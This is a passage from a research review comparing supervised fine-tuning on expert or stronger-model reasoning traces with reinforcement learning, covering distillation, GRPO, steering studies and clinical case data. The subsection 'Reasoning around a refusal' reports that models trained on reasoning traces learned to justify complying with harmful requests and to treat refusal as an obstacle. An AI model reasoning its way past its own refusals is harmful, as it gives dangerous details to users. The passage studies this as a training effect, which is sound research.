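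The method also needs a capable starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, solved 24 percent of BeyondAIME within 128 attempts both before and after training, and its pass@1 fell from 0.64 to 0.47 percent. A Llama model of the same size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 45 to 57 percent with a limit of 4,096 tokens. This difference is expected under the elicitation view, because a model must already be able to follow and expand the expert's argument to rewrite the solution into something it can learn.

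Traces from a much stronger model, where one is available, are about as useful as expert solutions. Training on the same number of tokens from Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model gave a pass@128 of 55 percent at the 4,096-token limit, compared with 49 percent for DAIL. At the 512-token limit, DAIL scored higher, with 18 percent compared with 15. Expert solutions should therefore matter most for the strongest models, which have no better model to learn from.

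### Using a solution without copying it

Other researchers have looked for alternatives to plain imitation. Most of their experiments use another language model or an edited dataset as the "expert", so the results are better evidence about how to learn from solutions than about the value of solutions written by humans.

A model can learn to take the same steps as an expert while thinking in its own way. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split each of about 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 into its numbered steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, writes private reasoning in whatever form it likes and then writes the next step. A program compares this step with the expert's and gives a reward of

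$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the length of the matching stretches of text and $T$ is the combined length of the two steps. An identical step earns 1, and a step with nothing in common earns 0. The private reasoning earns nothing either way. Because a partly matching step earns partial credit, the model can learn from problems that it never solves.

Plain SFT on the same data lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average across four mathematics tests from 24.6 to 16.6 percent with the full reasoning traces and to 16.3 percent with only the final solutions. Training with stepwise rewards instead raised the average to 27.6 percent, and ordinary RLVR afterwards brought it to 28.3. A reward for matching the whole solution at once gave 25.9, so splitting the solution into steps helped. But the gain also depended on discarding training examples where all the model's attempts earned nearly the same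 reward. Without this filter, the average was 24.7, about the same as before training.

Like the SFT loss, the reward favours the expert's solution over other correct ones. A model that counts the numbers divisible by 3 but not 5, and then those divisible by 5 but not 3, will get the right answer, but it will earn little reward because its steps don't match the inclusion–exclusion solution. Deng and colleagues also expect their method to be less useful for tasks that "require holistic intuition", which don't divide into steps. That would include much of what experts call judgement.

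The method did better on software, where an action is a command the model runs. After training on 5,000 sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 7-billion-parameter model fixed 8.6 percent of the real programming problems in SWE-Bench Verified, up from 3.2 percent. Another group's SFT model, built on the same base model, fixed 4.2 percent but was trained on different data.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* uses the rationale as a temporary hint. The model first tries each problem alone. If all its attempts fail, it sees part of the rationale in the next round of training, and more after each further failure. Once the model succeeds without help, the hint shrinks again. The model trains on a solution written with a hint only if that solution earns a higher reward than every attempt without one. It then learns to produce the solution from the problem alone.

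Hints help most on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 0.8 percent. If a hint raises the success rate to 10 percent per attempt, using it in four of the eight attempts increases that chance to about 35 percent.

A small Qwen model averaged 16.1 percent on four mathematics tests before training, 19.7 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 26.8 percent with hints. Its average on three tests of general and scientific knowledge rose from 28.3 to 32.2 percent, although all the training problems were mathematical. The sample hints read more like a tutor's questions than an expert's solution. For example, one begins, "Think about the original number of edges on a rectangular prism."

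A simulation in the same paper tested rationales that were partly wrong. Solving a hard problem took four difficult decisions, and the rationales were wrong about three of the eight kinds of decision. Adding SFT on these rationales to reinforcement learning gave 12.8 percent accuracy on new hard problems, because the model copied the errors. Using the rationales as hints and keeping only answers that passed the check gave 99.5 percent. Showing the full rationale throughout training gave the worst result, because the model learned to read the answer from the rationale and its accuracy fell to chance without it.

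Developers can also vary how much weight the expert's solution gets in the loss. *RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets this weight by having the model attempt each problem several times during training. The weight is large if the model usually fails, and shrinks if it usually succeeds, so that the model's own correct solutions make up more of the training. On 10,000 worked mathematics solutions, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 10.7 to 27.7 percent, while plain SFT raised it to 13.5 percent.

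Most of that difference does not come from the adjustment for difficulty. The method also includes the token weighting from dynamic fine-tuning, which reached 24.2 percent on its own. When Miao and colleagues removed only the adjustment for difficulty, the average fell by 2.2 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method beat dynamic fine-tuning by 0.3 points.

For agents that operate websites, recorded actions may be worth copying even when the reasons attached to them aren't. *WEASEL* (Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that training on reasons written by a different model could harm Qwen3-8B, so it kept each recorded click or keystroke and had Qwen3 write its own reason for it. The recordings were generated from online tutorials, not taken from experts at work. On unfamiliar websites, the untrained model completed 16.4 percent of tasks, and ordinary SFT barely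 changed that, at 16.5 percent. Self-written reasons raised the rate to 18.2 percent, and also choosing the training steps more carefully raised it to 21.2 percent. The test has only 165 tasks, so self-written reasons alone helped the model complete about three more tasks.

| Method | Score | Before training | Plain SFT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for matching steps (Deng and colleagues) | Mathematics average | 24.6% | 16.6% | 27.6% |
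| Weighting by difficulty (Miao and colleagues) | Mathematics average | 10.7% | 13.5% | 27.7% |
| Self-written reasons (Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues) | Web tasks completed | 16.4% | 16.5% | 18.2% |

The models and tests differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. In each row, though, the same expert material helped more when the model had some freedom to depart from its wording.

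### Reasoning written by clinicians

Few studies have trained models on reasoning written by clinicians. Most medical reasoning data used for training comes from general-purpose language models, and the review *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (2025) warns that unchecked machine-written reasoning can teach a model to sound fluent while making logical errors. Some projects use both sources. For example, *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes a rare-disease model whose developers started with a small set of records that included clinician-written reasoning.

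The largest experiment uses case reports, articles in which doctors describe an unusual patient and explain how they reached the diagnosis. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, call theirs the first study to show that training directly on clinician-written diagnostic reasoning works. They started with 98,994 open-access reports and used language models to select suitable ones and split each into a case description, a list of reasons and a diagnosis. This left 14,489 cases. Four physicians checked 100 randomly chosen cases and judged the reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93 percent of them.

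The lists weren't continuous arguments, so the researchers had the model they were about to train join the reasons into prose without adding anything. They chose that model to keep a stronger model's knowledge out of the text. As in DAIL, the model learned from an expert's content in the model's own wording, but here it did not fill in missing steps.

Fine-tuning on about 13,000 of these cases helped all three models tested. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on new cases rose from 16.1 to 27.8 percent with one attempt, and from 33.2 to 47.9 percent with ten. Unlike DAIL, this training made the first attempt much better. The gain extended beyond the format of the training cases. On 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are longer and come from a single hospital, the model's accuracy with one attempt rose from 7.0 to 16.9 percent.

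It's less clear that the model learned to reason like a clinician, because the reported results include no model trained on the same cases with the diagnoses alone. Case reports favour rare and complicated diseases, so a model could improve just by learning that such diseases exist and what they look like. The researchers also measured what share of the clinician's reasons appeared in the model's reasoning. For Llama this rose only from 45.1 to 48.5 percent, although its single-attempt accuracy rose by more than two-thirds. For Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 32.4 to 48.6 percent, which fits better with the model learning the reasons themselves.

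The comparison with diagnoses alone matters because, in the dementia study by Su and colleagues, labels alone did better than rationales followed by labels. Case reports share one of the features that caused trouble in that study, because their writers already knew the diagnosis when they explained their reasons. They also knew it when they chose which symptoms and test results to mention, whereas a doctor with a new patient still has to decide which tests to order.

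Mendes and colleagues also tried DAIL on health questions, using 1,529 examples and giving the teacher both the expert's answer and the marking scheme. Qwen2.5's overall score on a harder set of questions stayed at 0.16 after training. Its answers took the patient's context into account slightly more often but followed instructions slightly less well.

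## Training on reasoning written by stronger models

Human experts write slowly and leave out steps. A strong language model can write thousands of worked solutions in a day, including false starts, and developers can train weaker models on them. In 2023, the best-known experiments suggested that models trained this way learn little beyond the stronger model's style. By early 2025, such models were solving competition problems that GPT-4o nearly always failed. The training text had changed from mostly finished answers to long reasoning traces.

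### Style without substance in 2023

The low expectations come partly from an experiment with human answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 questions and answers. Three-quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

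Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that fine-tuning only teaches a model what formats to use when interacting with people. In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers raised the ratings, but more examples of the same kind did not.

This is good evidence about style but much weaker evidence about ability. The prompts were requests for things like parenting advice or a recipe, and the raters chose the answer they liked better. A model could have become better or worse at hard problems without its score changing.

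Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed that such ratings can mislead. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best fine-tuned model's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

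The students had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the student also used a list 81 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the base model and 83 percent for ChatGPT itself when it answered again. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, one student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

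Imitation worked better on a narrow task. Training on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers raised the largest model's accuracy on a test of such questions from 20 to 27 percent, close to ChatGPT's 31. Training on the general conversations lowered it to 15. The test counts only exact matches, which favors terse answers over chatty ones, so format may explain part of both changes. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model helps far more than additional imitation data.

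Other researchers compared models token by token before and after chat training. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports that they found much of the difference in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but adds that reasoning ability may not be so superficial.

### The reversal of 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model trained largely with reinforcement learning, along with several smaller models fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples generated with R1. The 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned model solved 72.6 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 44.6 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview and 9.3 percent for GPT-4o in the tests reported in *DeepSeek-R1*.

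*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared the students with their base models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose from 32.3 to 94.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.0 to 97.5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. Part of the rise must come from the students answering more reliably, since base models sometimes don't answer the question at all. But a language model graded the answers, so correct answers in the wrong format should have counted.

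In the same month, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got surprisingly good results with 1,000 examples in *s1*. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace for each. They then discarded most questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, and sampled the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the selected examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

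At test time, they also used a trick called budget forcing. When the model tries to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait". In their example, the model has counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added "Wait" it rechecks the word and finds the third.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared their model with other 32-billion-parameter students available in early 2025:

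| Model | Training examples and teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 from Gemini | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 from Gemini | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 from R1 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's student | 800,000 from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

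The AIME column covers only 30 problems, so the gain from budget forcing amounts to two more problems solved. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores from 56.7 to 80.0 percent for repeated runs of DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student on the same 30 problems. The improvement on MATH-500 is more reliable, since s1 solved 43 more problems than the model it started from.

*s1* resembles *LIMA*, applied to reasoning, in that training on all 59,000 examples added little to the result from 1,000. Those 1,000 traces probably didn't teach the model much mathematics, since training took only 26 minutes, an automatic grader judged just 53.6 percent of the traces correct, and the model had already been through Alibaba's own post-training. But the selection mattered a great deal. A thousand examples chosen at random, or only for their length or variety, gave AIME scores about 30 points lower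 on average. The examples seem to have done more than prompt the model to write at length, because otherwise the longest traces should have worked well.

### Training on mathematics, testing on science

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reasoning traces, because the student models differ in their questions, teachers and starting models. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied these factors one at a time. They took 20,480 mathematics problems, had Qwen3-32B write a long reasoning trace and a final write-up for each, and kept only solutions with correct answers. They trained base models, so that earlier chat training could not confound the results, and tested them on mathematics and other subjects.

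Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight passes through the data. After one pass, the model was much better at mathematics, had gained little in science and programming, and had become worse at following instructions. Earlier studies had stopped at about this point, and their results supported the view, associated with a 2025 comparison by Chu and colleagues, that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. With more passes, scores on several subjects other than mathematics recovered from an initial dip and ended above the base model's.

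Answer length followed the opposite course. It rose sharply early in training, when the model kept exploring paths that led nowhere. Later the answers became shorter, and correct ones contained more checking. The model seems to have learned to reproduce the look of a reasoning trace well before it could use one, so a test in the middle of training would have found something like Gudibande and colleagues' imitators.

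Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the number of updates held fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 59.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 examples gave 48.0 and 46.8 percent. Cobbe and colleagues saw pass@100 fall with repetition, but Ren and colleagues averaged single attempts, so their scores would not show a similar loss of variety in the answers. The dip followed by a recovery is not universal either. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance on unfamiliar tasks rose first and then declined.

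Ren and colleagues then changed the training text and kept everything else the same:

| Qwen3-14B-Base trained on | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Traces and write-ups | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The same write-ups without traces | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
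| Traces for an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |

Deleting the reasoning traces removed almost all of the gain in mathematics and nearly four-fifths of the gain in science. The remaining write-ups contained the same methods and answers, so mathematical facts can't explain the difference. Length may explain part of it, because a model trained on short write-ups has less room to work things out before it answers. For instruction following, training on the write-ups alone worked slightly better.

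The arithmetic game was Countdown, which Gandhi and colleagues also used. Its traces contain a lot of trial, error and checking but no algebra, geometry or science. Training on them still nearly tripled the model's AIME score and raised its science score by 9 points. This is the clearest evidence so far that a procedure can carry over from one field to another, because the game could not have taught the knowledge the tests required. The model must already have had that knowledge. The same training raised the AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker base model, only from 1.7 to 2.3 percent.

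The table's last row uses the same problems as the second row, but the solutions come from NuminaMath, a collection drawn from mathematics websites. Ren and colleagues describe these solutions as "human-crafted", short and of mixed quality, with some steps missing. After training on them, the model did worse on every test in the table, and its programming score fell by almost half.

This isn't a fair trial of human experts. The NuminaMath solutions were worse than Qwen's write-ups as well as having different authors, and the experiment had no set of careful, complete human solutions to compare. Qwen's write-ups may also suit a Qwen student in ways that have nothing to do with quality. (For the full traces, at least, the family connection seems not to matter much, because using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher gave similar results.)

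The student's own ability also mattered. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same traces. The 14-billion-parameter model gained in every area, the 8- and 4-billion models gained less, and the 1.7-billion model barely improved or got worse, even in mathematics. The smaller models also kept writing very long answers after the largest had become more concise. They had apparently copied the length of the traces but not the reasoning that made the length useful.

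### Reasoning around a refusal

Training on traces made the models comply with harmful requests much more often, though none of the 20,480 problems involved such requests. Training on the write-ups alone had a much smaller effect, so the cause seems to be the reasoning habit rather than the mathematics.

Before training, the models often refused in one sentence. Afterwards they tended to start with a warning, write in their reasoning that the request might be "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details with a few caveats. A simple text-matching program found such self-justification in 6.3 percent of responses before training, 31.0 percent after training on write-ups, and 67.3 percent after training on traces. During training, the frequency of self-justification rose and fell almost exactly in step with the rate of harmful answers.

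Ren and colleagues suggest that this may be a form of generalisation. In nearly all the traces, the reasoning runs into an obstacle and gets past it, so the model may learn to persist and to treat a refusal as another obstacle. If that's right, developers can't avoid the problem just by checking the training data for dangerous content. The transfer is also incomplete, because the model has learned to keep looking for a way to the answer but not to judge when to stop.

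### What a student inherits from its teacher

Teacher models with similar abilities can produce quite different students. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, gave about 500,000 mathematics problems to an updated DeepSeek-R1 and to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and kept only traces that reached the correct answer. They then trained four base models separately on each teacher's traces. All four did better when trained on gpt-oss's traces. For the three Qwen models, the average score over five mathematics tests was about 5 points higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 50.5 percent with gpt-oss's traces and 29.5 percent with R1's.

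The students became much better at predicting R1's traces than those of gpt-oss, even though they learned less from R1's. The training loss settled between 0.2 and 0.3 for R1's traces and around 0.6 for gpt-oss's. When Li and colleagues looked at individual tokens, they found that R1's traces contain more routine steps that any model can predict, such as "3 + 2 = 5", which lower the average loss. The two losses were close at words where the reasoning changes direction, such as "Thus" or "Perhaps".

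To compare how the teachers reasoned, they had another language model classify every step. New ideas made up 33.3 percent of R1's steps and 22.5 percent of gpt-oss's. After proposing an idea, R1 went straight to another 53 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for gpt-oss. On the counting problem with 3 and 5, a model reasoning like R1 might suggest listing the numbers, then using a formula, then counting the numbers that don't qualify, before carrying out any of these. R1's student also jumped between ideas on new problems, and sometimes returned to a dead end it had already explored.

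Li and colleagues tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B on the half of R1's traces with the fewest words like "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Its average score rose from 57.4 to 59.6 percent, while training on the other half gave 56.2 percent. Dropping the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5 percent, so length was not the problem. The keyword filter closed less than half of the gap to the student trained on gpt-oss's traces, so either jumping between ideas is only part of the difference or counting keywords is a poor way to detect it.

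Each student learned its own teacher's way of exploring a problem, even though both sets of traces were long and correct and answered the same questions. This counts against the view that fine-tuning teaches only format, since such a habit is more than tone or layout, though it isn't the same as skill.

Much of a long trace still seems unnecessary. When Li and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the steps, R1's students performed almost as well and sometimes better, while gpt-oss's students declined more. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) cut a continuous stretch from the middle of each trace, removing about 20 percent of all tokens. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 67.5 percent on three tests after training on the shortened traces, and 65.8 percent after training on complete ones. Removing the beginning instead lowered the average to 59.9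 percent, and removing the end lowered it to 62.2. The researchers suggest that the model fills the gap from what it already knows, which is easier when it has both the setup of the problem and the final steps.

The survey by Yu and colleagues finds similar complications in the wider literature. Most studies favour longer traces, and one found that length matters more than problem difficulty. But another found that accuracy falls when traces are too short or too long. The best length increases with task difficulty and decreases with model capability. The survey also reports support for training on hard and varied problems, though weak models often learn more from short solutions or from a teacher closer to their own level. The number of examples seems to matter least. Fewer than 1,000 careful examples are often enough, and adding more has sometimes lowered performance.

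Yu and colleagues warn that many of these findings are only correlations. Longer traces usually come from harder problems, have a different structure and give the model more tokens to train on, so an experiment that changes the length changes these too. The finding about quantity depends heavily on the starting model. A thousand examples were enough for a 32-billion-parameter model with extensive earlier training, while the very large gains of the small Llama models came from hundreds of thousands of examples.

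### Looking inside the model

Test scores alone can't show whether a student model has learned a new procedure or started to use one it already had. Some researchers have therefore examined the models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token. If a pattern in these numbers goes with a certain behaviour, researchers can add the pattern while the model is running, which is called steering, and see whether the behaviour increases.

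Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used steering to study backtracking in DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student. They ran the student's traces through the original Llama, which had never trained on them. In the tenth of its 32 layers, they recorded the activations shortly before each point where the student had changed course, then subtracted the average activation to get a pattern specific to those moments. When they added this pattern to the student's activations, the student wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A pattern taken from the student was similar and had about the same effect.

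So the base model already had some information about when to backtrack. But adding the pattern to the base model did not make it backtrack at all, and neither did adding the student's pattern. Fine-tuning had connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Ward and colleagues present this as evidence that training repurposes what the base model has. This could equally well describe learning, which usually builds on existing knowledge. They studied only one student model, and the pattern often appeared without any backtracking, so it is at most part of the mechanism.

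*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reaches a similar conclusion from a different experiment. The researchers identified internal features that a model has both before and after SFT on reasoning, and others that only the base model has. The gain in reasoning disappeared when they prevented training from changing the shared features, but not when they did the same for the features found only in the base model. This shows that SFT works through features the model already had, but not that the base model could already reason with them. Steering the base model with the relevant features improved its performance by only 3.46 percent.

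The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Venhoff and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the backtracking study. They tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, and searched for an activation pattern that would make the base model take each kind. The base model then wrote the solution, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which pattern to add. If the base model can already take every kind of step and only fails to use them at the right time, this hybrid should do nearly as well as the reasoning model.

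For four models trained with reinforcement learning alone, steering closed about 76 percent of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. For five models trained on a teacher's traces, one of which had reinforcement learning afterwards, it closed about 11 percent. The difference remained when the starting model was the same. Qwen2.5-32B solved 61 percent of MATH-500 without steering. Steering it to imitate the model trained with reinforcement learning raised this to 82 percent, but steering it to imitate DeepSeek's student raised it only to 66 percent. Both of the imitated models scored above 95 percent. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, and that distillation teaches it new ones.

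That inference depends on their interpretation of the method's failure, and they acknowledge that the low figure could instead reflect a limit of their search for patterns. It could also reflect differences in wording. They chose the patterns that best predicted the reasoning model's next token, and a student of R1 differs from its base model in wording as well as in procedure. With Qwen2.5-32B, disagreements between the base and reasoning models required steering on about 23 percent of tokens for R1's student and 12 percent for the other model. A dozen patterns may be too few to reproduce the student's wording, even if the base model can already carry out the reasoning. The hybrid also closed more of the gap for the larger distilled models than for the smaller ones, which is consistent with larger base models already having more of the teacher's steps.

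### Bringing out an ability or teaching one

Neither reading explains all of the evidence. If fine-tuning only brings out existing ability, that would explain why 1,000 partly wrong traces were enough for *s1*, and why training on a number game made a strong model better at science but barely helped a weaker one with mathematics. It doesn't easily explain the inherited habits that Li and colleagues found, or the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, in which distillation enabled a model to solve problems that its base model missed even in many attempts.

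The amount of training probably matters. A small set of traces can do little more than help a capable model do something it can nearly do already, while several hundred thousand could be enough to teach a weaker model. Lambert makes much the same distinction between light and heavy fine-tuning. Next-token training can certainly teach a model an entirely new procedure, as it did when Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers to solve mazes, though those models learned only one task in one format.

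An experiment could test whether the training only brings out an ability the base model already has or teaches it the procedure. Researchers would pretrain two models on the same text, except that they would remove all reasoning traces from one model's copy and, as far as possible, every passage in which a writer tries something, notices a mistake and corrects it. They would then fine-tune both models on the Countdown traces and test them on algebra and science. The model pretrained on filtered text should gain little or nothing if the training only brings out an ability, whereas both should improve by similar amounts if it teaches the procedure. Repeating the test with 1,000 and with 100,000 traces would show whether the answer depends on the number of traces.

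None of these researchers tried this, and it would be expensive, though a fairly small model might be enough. The Allen Institute has published Olmo 3's training data, so the text is available to filter. Filtering it would be the hard part, because people correct themselves all over the internet, and a model that had read even a small share of those passages might have learned enough about self-correction for fine-tuning on the traces to bring it out.

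## Direct comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The students in those experiments learned from other models' solutions, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own. Several research groups have trained copies of the same model with each method to see which method leads to better performance on unfamiliar tasks. In early comparisons, reinforcement learning did clearly better. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) used as many solutions for supervised fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning and found almost no difference. But most of the solutions used for fine-tuning came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

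### How GRPO works

Suppose a model samples eight rollouts for the counting problem about 3 and 5. Two of them reach 41 and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how much better that rollout did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct rollouts and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to each rollout's advantage.

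Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. If only one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38, and the failure gets −2.65. GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. Once a token from a successful rollout is, say, 20 percent more probable than when the model sampled it, raising its probability further does not improve the training objective.

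If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will produce no correct rollout in 92 percent of groups of eight.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) identifies a second weakness, that every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. As in SFT, a mistake the model later corrects, such as "53 − 6 = 47", becomes more probable along with its correction. If a rollout gets every step right but miscopies the last number, all its correct steps become less probable. These errors in credit partly cancel over many rollouts, since sound steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones.

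### Changing the rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title became the debate's slogan, compared the two methods on two tasks with rules that could be changed after training. In the first, the model sees four playing cards and has to combine their values into 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, so an ace, a three, a six and a king could give 10 × 3 − 6 × 1. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so the same cards needed a different solution, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3. The prompt always stated which rule applied.

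The second task was to follow directions through real city streets. The model learned to turn with compass commands such as "northeast" and then had to use commands such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text version and an image version. The image versions also allowed a test in which the rules stayed the same but the pictures changed.

Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on each task, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for both. The SFT examples were correct expert answers. The reinforcement learning used PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that estimates advantages with a second network.

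| Changed condition in the test | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Turning commands, text (steps correct) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Turning commands, images (steps correct) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards after training on black ones | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
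| Other cities after training on New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

SFT made the model worse in every row, and reinforcement learning made it better. After SFT, one score fell to 1.3 percent, which is lower than random guessing among the six available commands would achieve, so the model can't simply have lost its sense of direction. In one example, a similarly overtrained model still follows the training rule.

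The evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is weaker than the evidence that SFT memorises. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed 85 percent of the card problems under the new rule. The result in the last row looks much better, with 14 routes completed instead of 3, but the test covered only 18 routes.

The training material also differed between the two methods. In the card game, reinforcement learning allowed up to five tries per problem, with a message after each failure, while the SFT examples went straight from the cards to a correct answer. With computation held fixed, reinforcement learning with one try per problem improved performance under the new rule by 0.48 points, and with ten tries by 5.99. Chu and colleagues also trained a model with SFT on examples that included earlier mistakes and the messages about them, and it still got worse under the new rule.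 Repeated tries with feedback therefore explain much of the gain from reinforcement learning, but their absence can't explain SFT's decline.

Giving both methods equal computation may also have hurt SFT. The researchers estimate that reinforcement learning used about two-thirds of its computation to generate attempts. With the same amount of computation, SFT could train on roughly three times as many tokens, all of them following the old rule.

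Reinforcement learning also needed SFT to get started. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original Llama model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses and the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero without SFT, and Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting model. Reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule when it started from a model heavily overtrained with SFT.

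### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a larger departure from the training data than a changed card value. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they asked whether training on mathematics alone helps with other subjects. Among more than 20 openly available reasoning models, those trained with reinforcement learning carried more of their gains over to other subjects. These models also differed in many other ways, so the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on a single set of mathematics problems. One copy learned from Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces that reached correct answers. Another was trained with GRPO, and its only feedback was whether its own answers were correct.

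| Test | Base model | SFT on traces | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

SFT transferred to other kinds of reasoning. Over four reasoning tests outside mathematics, the average score rose from 30.2 percent to 45.3 with SFT and to 51.0 with GRPO. (The paper prints 60.0 for GRPO, but the four GRPO scores average 51.0.) The two methods differed much more on tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, where the average fell from 45.7 percent to 21.1 with SFT and rose to 53.2 with GRPO.

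Some of that drop probably comes from the format of the answers. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. A model that scores 2.3 percent is probably not answering in the format the scoring program requires. The result also depends on how long SFT runs. Ren and colleagues trained the same base model for longer with the same teacher and found that instruction following improved slightly.

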